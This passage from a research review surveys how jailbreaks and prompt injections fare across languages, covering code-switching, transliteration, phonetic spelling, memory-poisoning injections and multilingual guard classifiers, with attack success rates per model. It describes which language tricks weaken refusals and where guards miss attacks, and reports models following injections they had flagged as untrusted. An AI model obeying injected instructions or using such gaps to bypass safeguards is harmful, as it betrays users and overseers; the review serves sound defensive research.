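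The explanation they propose has two parts. In what they call subthreshold activation, the model represents the harm, but too weakly along the direction that matters for refusal. They model refusal as a threshold decision:

r · h > τ

Here h is the activation vector, τ is the threshold and r is the refusal direction. Adding r to the activations induces refusal, and removing it suppresses refusal. Only the component of the harm signal along r counts toward the threshold. In a hypothetical case with a signal of strength 10 and a threshold of 3, a signal at 60° to r contributes 10 × cos 60° = 5, so the model refuses. At 85° it contributes 0.9, so the model answers, even though a probe could still detect the harm signal.

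The other part, "semantic recovery failure", is a collapse of the harm representation, which leaves little signal at any angle. Ifebi and colleagues find the first failure mainly in the third tier, and the second in the lowest tier and in transliterated text. They classify most cases as a mixture of the two.

The case for the first failure starts with the third tier, where the probes can detect harm in requests that the models often answer. The evidence that this signal points the wrong way is weaker. Ifebi and colleagues measured the angle between each language's harm directions and those of English, which was 40° to 65° in the top tier and 85° to 90° in the bottom one. But their analysis also finds that harm and refusal are geometrically distinct, so an angle to the English harm directions doesn't show how the signal relates to refusal. The angles are also hard to interpret. Each probe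 learned thousands of weights from only 770 prompts, so many quite different sets of weights would fit about equally well, and two unrelated directions in such a large space are almost always close to 90° apart. A wide angle could therefore mean that the model represents harm differently in that language, or just that the probe estimated the direction badly.

In another analysis, they started from the refusal direction and searched for directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts across languages. Only the first direction separated the two groups well in languages other than English. Its margin, the average gap between the groups, was 9.7 in English and 5.3 in other languages for Qwen, 6.1 and 3.8 for Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama. The margin was near zero for the bottom tier and for Swahili, which fits Swahili's unusually high attack success rate.

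Ifebi and colleagues claim that weak harm signals give the refusal mechanism too little input. If so, languages with stronger harm signals should also have stronger refusal signals. This pattern holds only for Qwen, where the correlation across languages is 0.53. The correlation is strongly negative for Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68). The team didn't alter any activations to see whether refusal returned, so the causal claim remains untested.

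The main geometric measurements also come only from plain translation, so the idea that transliteration makes the harm representation collapse is inferred from attack success rates. But a model that has lost the meaning of a request is unlikely to give an attacker a useful answer, in which case a 98% success rate is mostly an artifact of the scoring. If the answers are useful, the meaning must have survived. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) suggests that some of it does. Romanized text shared little of its internal representation with the same language in its native script, but Llama 3 8B could still translate romanized Russian and, less well, romanized Hindi into English.

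Changing the script can also help defenders. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found that romanization lowered jailbreak success from 75.5% to 41.6%. The underlying tasks were harmless, however, so these rates don't measure compliance with harmful requests. The models also had to reply in a fixed format, and a malformed reply counted as an abstention, so some of the apparent safety may come from models that struggled with romanized text.

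### Why mixing languages might weaken refusal

Ifebi and colleagues attribute the effect of code-switching to disrupted language identification. On this account, a model identifies the language of a text and processes it accordingly, and mixing languages disrupts the identification. Their evidence is that the effect of code-switching depends less on a language's resource tier than the effect of translation does. They didn't measure language identification and leave that test to future work. Cohere Labs' volunteers arrived at a similar hypothesis, but they examined the model's internals on only one prompt.

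In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025), Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues propose instead that harmful words in mixed-language prompts lose their influence on the answer. They mixed English into ten other languages, with about 40% English in each prompt. On their general test set, the share of harmful answers rose from 9% to 68% for a small Phi model, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B. They then used attribution, a method that estimates how much each input word contributed to the output. Where a safe answer had turned into a harmful one, the harmful words contributed much less than before.

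That loss might result from the change in behavior. A refusal responds to the harmful words, while a compliant answer must address the rest of the request, so the weights could differ whatever caused the model to comply. In a more informative second experiment, Banerjee and colleagues translated only the most toxic word of an English question into Bengali, and Mistral's rate was 28%, compared with 64% for full mixing. Translating less toxic words instead had almost as much effect as full mixing, with rates averaging about 65% across languages, compared with 72%. The surrounding sentence seems to matter more than the harmful word, which is hard to reconcile with the high rates in Minionese, where only the harmful phrase changes language. The different scoring rules may explain some of the conflict.

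A third explanation is tokenization, since a tokenizer can split an unusually spelled word into fragments that the model may not associate with harm. In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) tested Hindi-English mixtures with standard spelling and with the informal, sound-based spelling common in text messages. GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate was 10% in English, 24% in mixtures with standard spelling and 50% in mixtures with informal spelling. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 6%, 34% and 63%. At least 95% of the two models' non-refusing answers were relevant to the request, so a failure to understand the requests can't explain the rise. On Gemma and Mistral, however, mixtures with informal spelling worked slightly less well than those with standard spelling.

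Inside Llama, a probe trained on English prompts classified informally spelled prompts with about 99% accuracy in layers 7 to 17, but its accuracy fell to chance from layer 24. Aswal and Jaiswal then retrained the later layers to treat the two kinds of text alike, and attack success on a separate set of prompts fell from 46% to 22%. The gap can therefore be partly repaired without new refusal examples. This result doesn't prove that the tokenizer caused the gap, since the retraining could also repair a gap that began elsewhere. The probe's drop to chance is also ambiguous, because a shift in its scores could cause the drop even if the ranking of the prompts stayed intact.

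### Mixing languages on larger models

Researchers had measured the effect of mixing well before Minionese. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, had GPT-4o combine the ten language versions of each MultiJail prompt into one request. They report 46.7% more successful attacks than in English. The rates they give for individual models, in percent, show a larger increase:

| | English | Javanese | Mixed |
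|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4 | 19.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 28.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 37.2 | 43.2 |

Mixing languages roughly doubled the attack success rate on every model, or slightly more. The headline figure matches Qwen's rate for mixed requests and may come from it. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 99% to 54%, much more than its attack success rate rose, so at least a fifth of its answers to mixed requests were neither refusals nor harmful.

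The average request contained almost eight languages, far more than in ordinary code-switching. Attacks that mixed only two languages were less effective, but still more effective than attacks in a single language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a later test by Song and colleagues, in which mixed-language prompts bypassed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 up to 67% of the time and those of GPT-4 up to 40%.

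Some newer models refuse mixed-language requests much more reliably. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) split 190 harmful requests into the instruction (such as "write a guide") and the harmful content, and put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of requests in all nine combinations, while Mistral Small 4 refused between 74% and 88%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe answers to 3% of the English requests and 9–12% when the harmful content was in Chinese or Spanish. Translating only the instruction made little difference, possibly because it is shorter than the harmful content. Chinese and Spanish are both high-resource languages, so these results can't show whether the same models would refuse a mixture of English and Zulu.

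With speech, a model also has to recognize the words before it can judge them. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) turned 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts into synthetic speech in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in every pair of these languages. Native speakers checked the recordings. The table gives the average results for harmful prompts on nine audio models, in percent. A deflection is an answer that neither refuses nor addresses the request.

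| | One language | English and another | Two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 81.5 | 79.3 | 69.8 |
| Deflected | 2.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Jailbroken | 16.4 | 17.0 | 20.9 |

Mixing English with another language made almost no difference. When two languages other than English were mixed, refusals fell by about 12 points, but deflections replaced most of them, and successful jailbreaks rose by only 4.5 points. Some of that rise may come from the absence of English, which was usually the safest language in the test and is included in the one-language average. The judge also agreed with human raters least often on these recordings, 77% of the time, and most disagreements were over whether an answer was a deflection or a jailbreak.

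The harmless prompts help distinguish unsafe behavior from misunderstanding. Models answered 71% of them when they were written in a single language and 56% when they were written in mixtures without English, so the models understood the mixtures less well. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that poorer understanding should by itself produce fewer jailbreaks, yet the number rose.

They also tried a defense, instructing the models to restate unclear speech in English and check the speaker's intent before answering. Voxtral, the most vulnerable model, then complied with 22% of harmful requests instead of 48%. But it also answered only 22% of harmless requests, down from 83%, and GPT-4o answered only 8%, down from 84%.

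## Prompt injection in languages other than English

Researchers have measured jailbreaks in dozens of languages, but they have tested prompt injection much less in languages other than English. The few tests suggest that an English injection still works when the surrounding document is in another language, and that translating an injection out of English often weakens it. Agents may also be easier to attack when the user writes in a language other than English, but the main evidence for this has serious problems.

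### Why jailbreak results may not carry over

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) points out that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions, because they look legitimate to it. A model's refusal rate for harmful requests in Swahili is therefore a poor guide to how often it would obey a Swahili instruction injected in an email.

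A model's command of the language matters too. To succeed, an injection has to get through three steps:

P(success) = P(model understands it) × P(model follows it, once understood) × P(model completes the action, once it tries)

If a model knows a language poorly, the first and third probabilities fall. If its safety training hardly covered the language, the second rises. These invented numbers show how the effects can cancel out:

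| | Understands | Follows | Completes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9% |
| Another language, which the model knows poorly | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 10% |
| The same language, after the model has learned it well | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 23% |

In the second row, attacks succeed about as often as in English, even though the model is two and a half times as likely to follow an injection that it understands. The weakness shows up only when a later model learns the language better without also learning to resist injections. More generally, Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, and they warn against mistaking a failure to follow instructions for security.

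Two studies, one by Marx and Dunaiski and the other by Talokar and colleagues, found signs that poor translation and clumsy tool use hinder attackers. Both tested other kinds of attack, not instructions hidden in outside content.

### Three languages in one attack

In an indirect injection, the user's task, the surrounding document and the injected instruction can each be in a different language. For example, a user might ask an assistant in Hindi about a hotel's Japanese-language website, where someone has hidden an instruction in English.

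The language of the task could affect how well the agent understands what the user wants. The language of the document could affect how much the injected instruction stands out. The language of the instruction could affect whether the model understands it and whether its training in resisting injections applies. If a study changes several of these languages at once, its results can't show which one made the difference.

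Injections on real websites are often in a different language from the page they appear on. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) collected 38,675 web pages with injections, most of them pages that a deployed browser agent had come across between September 2025 and September 2026, and recorded the languages of the page and the injection separately. In 24.4% of cases the two had no language in common, most often because an English injection was on a page in another language.

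That share depends partly on how the team found the injections. A classifier and a set of text patterns picked out suspicious pages, and three language models then voted on them. If these tools recognize English injections more reliably than others, the collection will underrepresent injections in other languages.

### Translating the injected instruction

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind translated English prompt injections into German, Spanish, French and Chinese and tested them on Gemini, changing only the language of the instruction. An automated search had produced the English texts against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no added defenses. In the scenario, a user's passport number appears earlier in the conversation, and Gemini then retrieves an email that the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds only if Gemini issues a correctly formatted command that would send the number to the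 attacker.

Translation made 74% of the texts less successful, and those that worked best in English were especially likely to get worse. Some texts that had rarely worked in English improved, most of all in Chinese. Shi and colleagues call these baseline results and say that they did not study other languages systematically.

The search had tuned each text to work in English, and translation loses some of that tuning, so the test doesn't show that Gemini resists injections better in German than in English. Chance may also have contributed, since texts with unusually high or low scores in one test tend to score closer to the average in the next. The team found this pattern, but it doesn't explain why Chinese improved the most. The test also predates Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on examples of injection attacks.

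A determined attacker would also do more than translate English injections. When Chen and colleagues gave seven agents injections as they had appeared online, the attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After an automated attacker repeatedly revised the injections in response to each agent's behavior, the rates rose to between 31% and 95%. An attacker who revised injections this way in Chinese might do much better than one who translated finished English ones.

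Spotlighting, a defense that Google tested, marks text from outside sources so that the model treats it as data rather than instructions. Google's version inserts a special token every eight characters. Shi and colleagues found that this works mainly by breaking up the usual tokens of the injected text. Eight characters of English hold a word or two, but a single Chinese or Japanese character can mean as much as a word, so longer stretches of an instruction stay intact. They therefore expect the defense to work poorly in those languages, but they report no test of this.

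### Changing the user's language

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of agent performance and security, translates the user's side of each task but leaves the tools and reference material in English, because many people who use agents in other languages have to work with English material. The benchmark has 805 tasks in English and 11 other languages. Of these, 400 are security tasks from the existing Agent Security Benchmark and cover prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool misuse. The rest test general assistance, mathematics and software engineering.

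Each of the four task types had its own agent. The general assistance agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1, answered 47.4% of questions correctly in English and an average of 35.8% in the other languages. Performance in mathematics and software engineering hardly changed, probably because much of the input for those tasks is formulas or code.

The security agent ran on GPT-5-mini, and the team repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2 7B. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The middle column shows the rates when the team translated the input back into English before passing it to the agent.

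| | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, input translated into English | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7 | – | 48.2 |
| Spanish | 39.2 | 35.7 | 57.6 |
| Italian | 39.2 | 35.5 | 59.2 |
| Russian | 39.5 | 37.2 | 61.5 |
| German | 40.0 | 38.7 | 65.0 |
| Hebrew | 40.5 | 48.0 | 57.1 |
| Arabic | 42.5 | 42.5 | 51.6 |
| Korean | 53.0 | 44.2 | 57.0 |
| Hindi | 55.0 | 48.0 | 63.3 |
| Japanese | 56.0 | 49.0 | 48.9 |
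| Portuguese | 57.0 | 30.5 | 63.8 |
| Chinese | 58.7 | 35.5 | 44.7 |

GPT-5-mini was more vulnerable in every other language than in English, by an average of 14.6 percentage points. Qwen2's average gap was about 9 points. GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable in Chinese, the language in which Qwen2 was least vulnerable. Hofman and colleagues attribute Qwen2's low vulnerability in Chinese and Japanese to its strength in those languages. If they are right, knowing a language well can help a model resist attacks more than it helps the attacker.

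However, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to language. GPT-5-mini's rates fall into two groups, 39% to 43% and 53% to 59%. Portuguese is in the higher group, while Spanish and Italian, which are closely related and also have plenty of training text, are in the lower one. A difference in how the team prepared or translated the tasks would explain this better than anything about Portuguese. Qwen2's gap is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists English at 53.4%, although its figures for most other languages nearly match those in the first table. If 53.4% is right, Qwen2 would be safer in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese than in English.

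It is also unclear whether the team translated the attacks. The paper lists the adversarial prompts among the material it preserved exactly, but later describes the attacks as direct translations of English jailbreak prompts. If the attacks stayed in English, the agent read a task in Hindi and an attack in its strongest language. The attack might then have succeeded more often because the agent had a weaker grasp of what the user wanted. If the attacks were in Hindi too, gaps in safety training could explain the result just as well. The overall rates also combine several attack types, so they don't isolate prompt injection.

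Translating the input into English first cut the average attack success rate from 47.3% to 40.4%, which closed about half the gap with English. Letting the agent decide whether to translate cut it only to 43.3%. Always translating lowered the rate by 26.5 points for Portuguese and 23.2 for Chinese, but did not change it for Arabic and raised it by 7.5 for Hebrew. With 400 tasks per language, chance alone could produce differences of a few points, but not the drops for Portuguese and Chinese.

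Hofman and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign of deeper differences in how models handle languages, but the agent in this test read only English, so its command of the original languages can't directly explain the gap. Two rounds of machine translation may have changed the wording of the tasks, much as repeated translation made attacks more successful in Minionese. Translating the results back before scoring could have introduced further errors. Native speakers judged that about 94% of the translations they checked preserved enough meaning to complete the task, so a small share were faulty from the start.

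Even perfect translation would be only a partial defense. An injection that survives translation reaches the agent as a clear English instruction, and the agent still has to recognize that the user didn't write it. The attack success rate in English was already high, at 32.7%.

### Changing the document's language

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) studies assistants that remember facts about their users across conversations. The attacker plants an instruction in a document that a user later gives to the assistant. If the attack works, the assistant saves a false memory, such as a preference for a certain brand, which can influence its answers long after the document is gone.

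For the multilingual test, the team used 200 documents, ten in each of 20 languages, including Amharic, Igbo, Hindi and Chinese. They kept the attack text in English. They also tested four defenses that rely on instructions to the model:

- A simple warning tells the model not to save memories because an outside document asks it to.
- An optimized warning is a version that an automated search has improved by testing it against attacks.
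- Marking wraps outside text in labels and adds a strict reminder not to save memories from it.
- The combined defense uses the simple warning and marking together.

The table shows how often, in percent, each model saved the false memory. The first figure in each cell is for English documents and the second is for documents in the other 20 languages. The English figures come from 500 tests in which the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the four columns with defenses, the attacker had adapted the attack to get around those defenses.

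| | No defense | Simple warning | Optimized warning | Marking | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 / 99.0 | 93.2 / 94.0 | 2.6 / 4.0 | 84.0 / 92.0 | 26.4 / 49.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 / 99.5 | 90.4 / 86.5 | 15.2 / 4.5 | 4.8 / 1.0 | 2.6 / 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 / 66.0 | 6.6 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 / 90.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 / 87.5 | 98.8 / 96.0 | 64.6 / 55.5 | 3.2 / 6.5 | 3.0 / 3.5 |
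| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 / 95.5 | 96.6 / 96.5 | 25.2 / 17.0 | 67.4 / 68.5 | 56.4 / 54.0 |

Without a defense, the language of the document had little effect on how often the injection succeeded. Several models' success rates were so close to 100% in English that the test could not have shown an increase. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate had the most room to rise or fall, and it barely changed. Placing an English instruction directly after an Amharic or Hindi article did not lead the models to ignore it, though the change of language might seem to make it easy to notice.

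The defenses were also about as effective as they had been with English documents. The main exception is GPT-5.4 with the combined defense, where the attack success rate rose from 26.4% to 49.5%. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the document's language may not be the cause, because the two sets also contained different kinds of documents. Of the 200 non-English documents, 188 were BBC articles and 12 were Wikipedia pages, while the English set also included code, court cases, emails and company filings.

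Other features of the system mattered far more. In a separate test in English, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory 97% of the time when the team imitated ChatGPT's setup, including its system prompt, memory tool and way of displaying documents. With a setup modeled on Claude's, the rate was 3%.

The attack text was always in English, so the results can't show whether an injection in Amharic would work or whether these defenses would stop it. Pulipaka and colleagues give only totals for all 20 languages, and ten documents would be too few to judge any one language. Their resource tiers wouldn't help much either, since they put Korean in the low-resource half and Hausa and Swahili in the other.

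The multilingual test also stops once the assistant has saved the memory. In the team's English tests, a separate memory manager retrieved the false memory in at least 90% of later conversations on a related topic. It is unknown whether the manager would retrieve an English memory as reliably for a user who writes in Amharic.

### Low-resource and mixed languages

Most injection benchmarks can't fill these gaps. Chen and colleagues compare ten, including their own, and list only three as having multilingual cases. No one appears to have published measurements of how often agents follow injections written in Zulu, Scots Gaelic or the other languages in which jailbreaks worked best in 2023.

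One very small test covers mixed languages. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (Madhusudhanan, 2026) used eight invented scenarios, each written in English, Tamil and Tanglish, a mixture of the two. Madhusudhanan checked every version by hand and ran them on Sarvam-105B, a model from an Indian company, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 16 attempts in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish.

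Madhusudhanan says these counts are too small to compare the languages, and his results show how misleading such counts can be. Turning on reasoning seemed to protect the model in the first four scenarios, where successful attacks fell from 5 of 12 to 1 of 11, but in the next four they rose from 2 of 12 to 3 of 12.

The study does include a control that larger ones could copy. Madhusudhanan also gave the model each target instruction through a trusted channel, where it was supposed to obey, and it did in 23 of 24 cases. Eight of the 24 cases were in Tamil, so the model followed at least seven of those. An inability to understand or carry out the attacker's instructions is therefore unlikely to explain the low attack success rate in Tamil. Without such a control, researchers studying a low-resource language can't tell whether a model resisted an injection or failed to understand it.

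A model may still follow an injection that it understands and even recognizes as one. Madhusudhanan could read the model's reasoning in three of the successful attacks on Sarvam-105B, and in two of those the model had identified the text as untrusted before following it. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger study, which tested 15 models both as agents and as detectors. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged that injection when asked to look for one.

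## Text classifiers that screen for attacks in many languages

A model that follows an injection can often recognize it when asked only to look for one, so it makes sense to screen text in a separate step. Text guards do this, but most catch fewer attacks in other languages than in English. Adding translated examples to the training data closes much of the gap, at least when the test is also machine-translated. False alarms are a bigger problem than the headline scores suggest, because many tests contain few harmless texts that resemble attacks.

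### How a text guard decides

Some text guards are encoders, models that turn a text into vectors but don't generate text. A final layer converts the vectors into a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. Other guards are language models that write a verdict. The guard in *SEALGuard* (Shan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) receives a list of unsafe categories and the user's message, and the first word of its reply, "safe" or "unsafe", is the decision.

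Developers can build either type from a model that has already learned many languages, then train it on labeled examples, mostly in English, to separate harmful texts from harmless ones. This training sets the boundary between the two mainly from English vectors. If the Bengali version of an attack produces a different vector from the English version, the guard can classify it as harmless even though the underlying model has learned Bengali.

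Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, measured how much this matters. They trained several models on 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, then tested them on 60 other prompts in English and ten more languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili. In a second round, they added translations of the training prompts into those ten languages to the training data. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks caught across all 11 languages.

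| | English training only | Translations added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.1 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.8 | 35.2 |
| DeBERTa, a small encoder | 47.3 | 97.0 |

With English training only, the Llama and Qwen models' vectors formed 11 separate clusters, one for each language. Adding translations helped every model except Qwen2.5, which Jiang and colleagues suspect was trained on too little text in these languages. But a guard doesn't seem to need examples in every language. They also tested their own detector, which builds on DeBERTa, on languages left out of its training data one at a time. It still caught 83% of the jailbreaks in Burmese and at least 93% in each of the other nine. Each language had only 30 jailbreaks, all from the same collection as the training prompts, so new kinds of attack could be harder to catch.

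Without any of this training, the large general models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 99.7% and 100% of the jailbreaks, respectively. But judging from their precision, they also flagged about 9% and 17% of the harmless prompts. Running a second large model on every request is also expensive.

Most studies of text guards report F1, which combines recall, the share of attacks that the guard catches, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

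F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 scores are usually multiplied by 100. A guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%. If half the texts are attacks, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 67, so a score near 67 on such a test doesn't show that a guard can tell attacks from harmless texts. If every text is an attack, the guard that flags everything scores 100.

### The gap in African and Southeast Asian languages

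*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could tell when a chatbot had broken a set of rules. The test material came from questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question. Two other models then wrote one conversation where the chatbot follows the rules and one where it breaks them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The table gives F1 scores for ten of the models.

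| | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
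| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The first five guards in the table, from NeMoGuard to CultureGuard, judge by fixed safety categories, so their English scores partly reflect a mismatch between those categories and the rules in this test. The last four models scored above 95 in English and lost 11 to 15 points when only the conversation changed language. PolyGuard shows no gap, but if about half the conversations break the rules, a guard that flagged everything would score higher.

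Translating the rules as well usually made results worse, and gpt-oss-safeguard 120B lost another 30 points. A developer would probably do better to leave the rules in English. But bad translation may explain some of that loss. Igbo conversations averaged 92% on an automated quality check, while Igbo rules averaged only 43%. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped every pair in which either part scored 70% or less, but they had native speakers check that cutoff in only four languages.

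Shan and colleagues' test is closer to attack detection. They used Google Translate to put harmful and harmless English prompts into nine languages: Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The table shows the percentage of plain harmful prompts that each of three existing guards caught.

| | English | Nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.8 | 49.6 |
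| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45 | 45 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7 | 29.4 |

The smaller Llama Guard was close to guessing, even though it seems to treat all languages equally. Of the prompts it flagged, 36% were harmful, the same share as in the whole test. Shan and colleagues also report larger drops for jailbreaks, to 41.0% for the 8B Llama Guard and 21.9% for OpenAI Moderation. Those drops are measured from plain requests in English to jailbreaks in all ten languages, so they mix the effect of the jailbreak with that of the language.

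Their own guard, SEALGuard, is a 7-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asian languages that they trained on 14,800 of the prompts. It caught 97% of the harmful prompts, up from 15% before training, and judging by its precision, it wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts all came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from other collections, so the guard could have learned to tell the collections apart rather than to recognize harm. The test also doesn't show how the guard handles a harmless question about a dangerous subject.

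### Which languages commercial guards cover

Microsoft trained and tested *Prompt Shields*, its guard against jailbreaks and injections, on eight languages, according to the product's documentation: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. The company says the guard can work in many others, but quality may vary and customers should run their own tests. Microsoft advertises support for more than 100 languages in its catalog entry for the wider service, *Azure AI Content Safety*. Apart from English, Chinese is the only one of the eight languages that also appears in the three studies above.

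Amazon tells customers in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that its guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. It also separates the languages for which it has tuned and tested its models from those for which it has only tested them. For prompt attacks, the list of supported languages depends on the customer's service tier.

Training a classifier on several languages doesn't guarantee good coverage. Jiang and colleagues describe Meta's Prompt Guard 2 as trained on attacks in English and other languages, yet it caught only 53% of the jailbreaks in their 11-language test. It raised few false alarms, so it might have caught more with a lower threshold.

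### Training on a few representative languages

Translating training data into every language is expensive. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages with examples in only 13. They started from XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages, and built their guard in four steps:

1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages, ran them through XLM-R and averaged the resulting vectors for each language.
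2. A clustering algorithm sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages.
3. They chose one or two languages with plenty of data from each group, among them English, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese and Arabic. They also counted Swahili as high-resource, which most studies don't.
4. They machine-translated about 30,000 labeled examples into the chosen languages and trained XLM-R on the result.

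The larger of the two guards averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English over six benchmarks. In 11 languages that were not in the training data, its averages ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, so it lost less than four points.

It is less clear that the clustering explains the result. A guard trained only on Hindi scored 86.3 on languages in the Indian group, compared with 82.7 for one trained only on Chinese. On languages in the East and Southeast Asian group, the Chinese guard scored less than a point higher than the Hindi one. Training on a language from the same group as the target languages therefore helps, but sometimes only slightly, and Bansal and Mishra don't compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen in some other way.

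The averages also don't show a weakness with harmless requests. One of the benchmarks, JailbreakBench, has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The larger CREST guard scored 78.1 on it in English, against 88.3 for Llama Guard 3. In Thai it scored 68.6, barely more than the 67 it would get by flagging everything. It scored 92.5 on the mixed-language prompts of *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, against Llama Guard's 76.9, but those prompts are all attacks, so false alarms couldn't lower the score.

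Nearly all the non-English results depend on machine translation for both training and testing. IndicSafe, a collection of texts in Indian languages, is an exception. The larger guard scored 81.8 on the original texts and 84.9 on their English translations, a gap small enough to suggest the method isn't just learning to recognize translated text.

CREST's main advantage is speed. Its larger version has about half a billion parameters, and Bansal and Mishra report that it runs more than ten times as fast as large guards. OmniGuard doesn't run a separate encoder because it uses activations that the guarded model has already computed.

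### Comparing prompts with stored attacks

A guard can also work without any training on labeled examples. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, stored 13,811 English attack prompts as embeddings, single vectors that each represent the meaning of a whole text. A multilingual embedding model gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, whatever their language. The guard embeds each new prompt and compares it with every stored attack:

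s(x) = max over c of f(x) · c

Here f(x) is the new prompt's embedding and c is a stored one. All embeddings have length 1, so the dot product f(x) · c is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Suppose a Russian prompt's three highest similarities are 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58. Its score is the highest of these, 0.71, so the guard would block it at a threshold of 0.66 but not at 0.75.

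The team tested this on four collections, using machine translation for Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts caught at thresholds that keep false alarms to about 1%.

| | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the same source as the stored attacks | 25.6 | 22.2 | 22.8 | 21.1 |
| Injections that follow common templates | 91.9 | 85.3 | 87.7 | 82.3 |
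| JailbreakBench | 23.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Aegis 2.0, varied unsafe content | 3.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

Changing the language reduced detection by at most about ten points, while changing the kind of attack reduced it by almost 90. The method works when an attack resembles a stored one, but it catches almost nothing in the most varied collection. The embedding model also matters. With a different one, the method caught only 8% of the attacks in Chinese in the first collection.

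The scores also shift between languages. In the first collection, holding false alarms to about 1% required a threshold of 0.79 in English but 0.73 to 0.75 in the other languages. A developer who kept the English threshold would catch fewer translated attacks than the table shows.

Alanova and colleagues instead fixed one threshold of 0.66 for all languages, which is much too low for English prompts in that collection. Even at 0.725, the guard flagged 28% of the harmless ones. Their most striking result is that the guard cut successful jailbreaks by an average of 96% on the first collection, which it couldn't have done if it caught only a quarter of the attacks. In another table for the same collection, the guard caught between 70% and 98% of attacks when it used the full set of stored attacks, with false-alarm rates of 29% to 55% in translation and 80% in English. The guard that achieved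 the 96% reduction therefore probably also blocked a large share of harmless prompts.

The guard should add little delay, because it embeds each prompt only once and then compares vectors. It also needs no translation. But someone has to keep adding new attacks to the collection, and larger collections produced more false alarms.

### Training on translated injections

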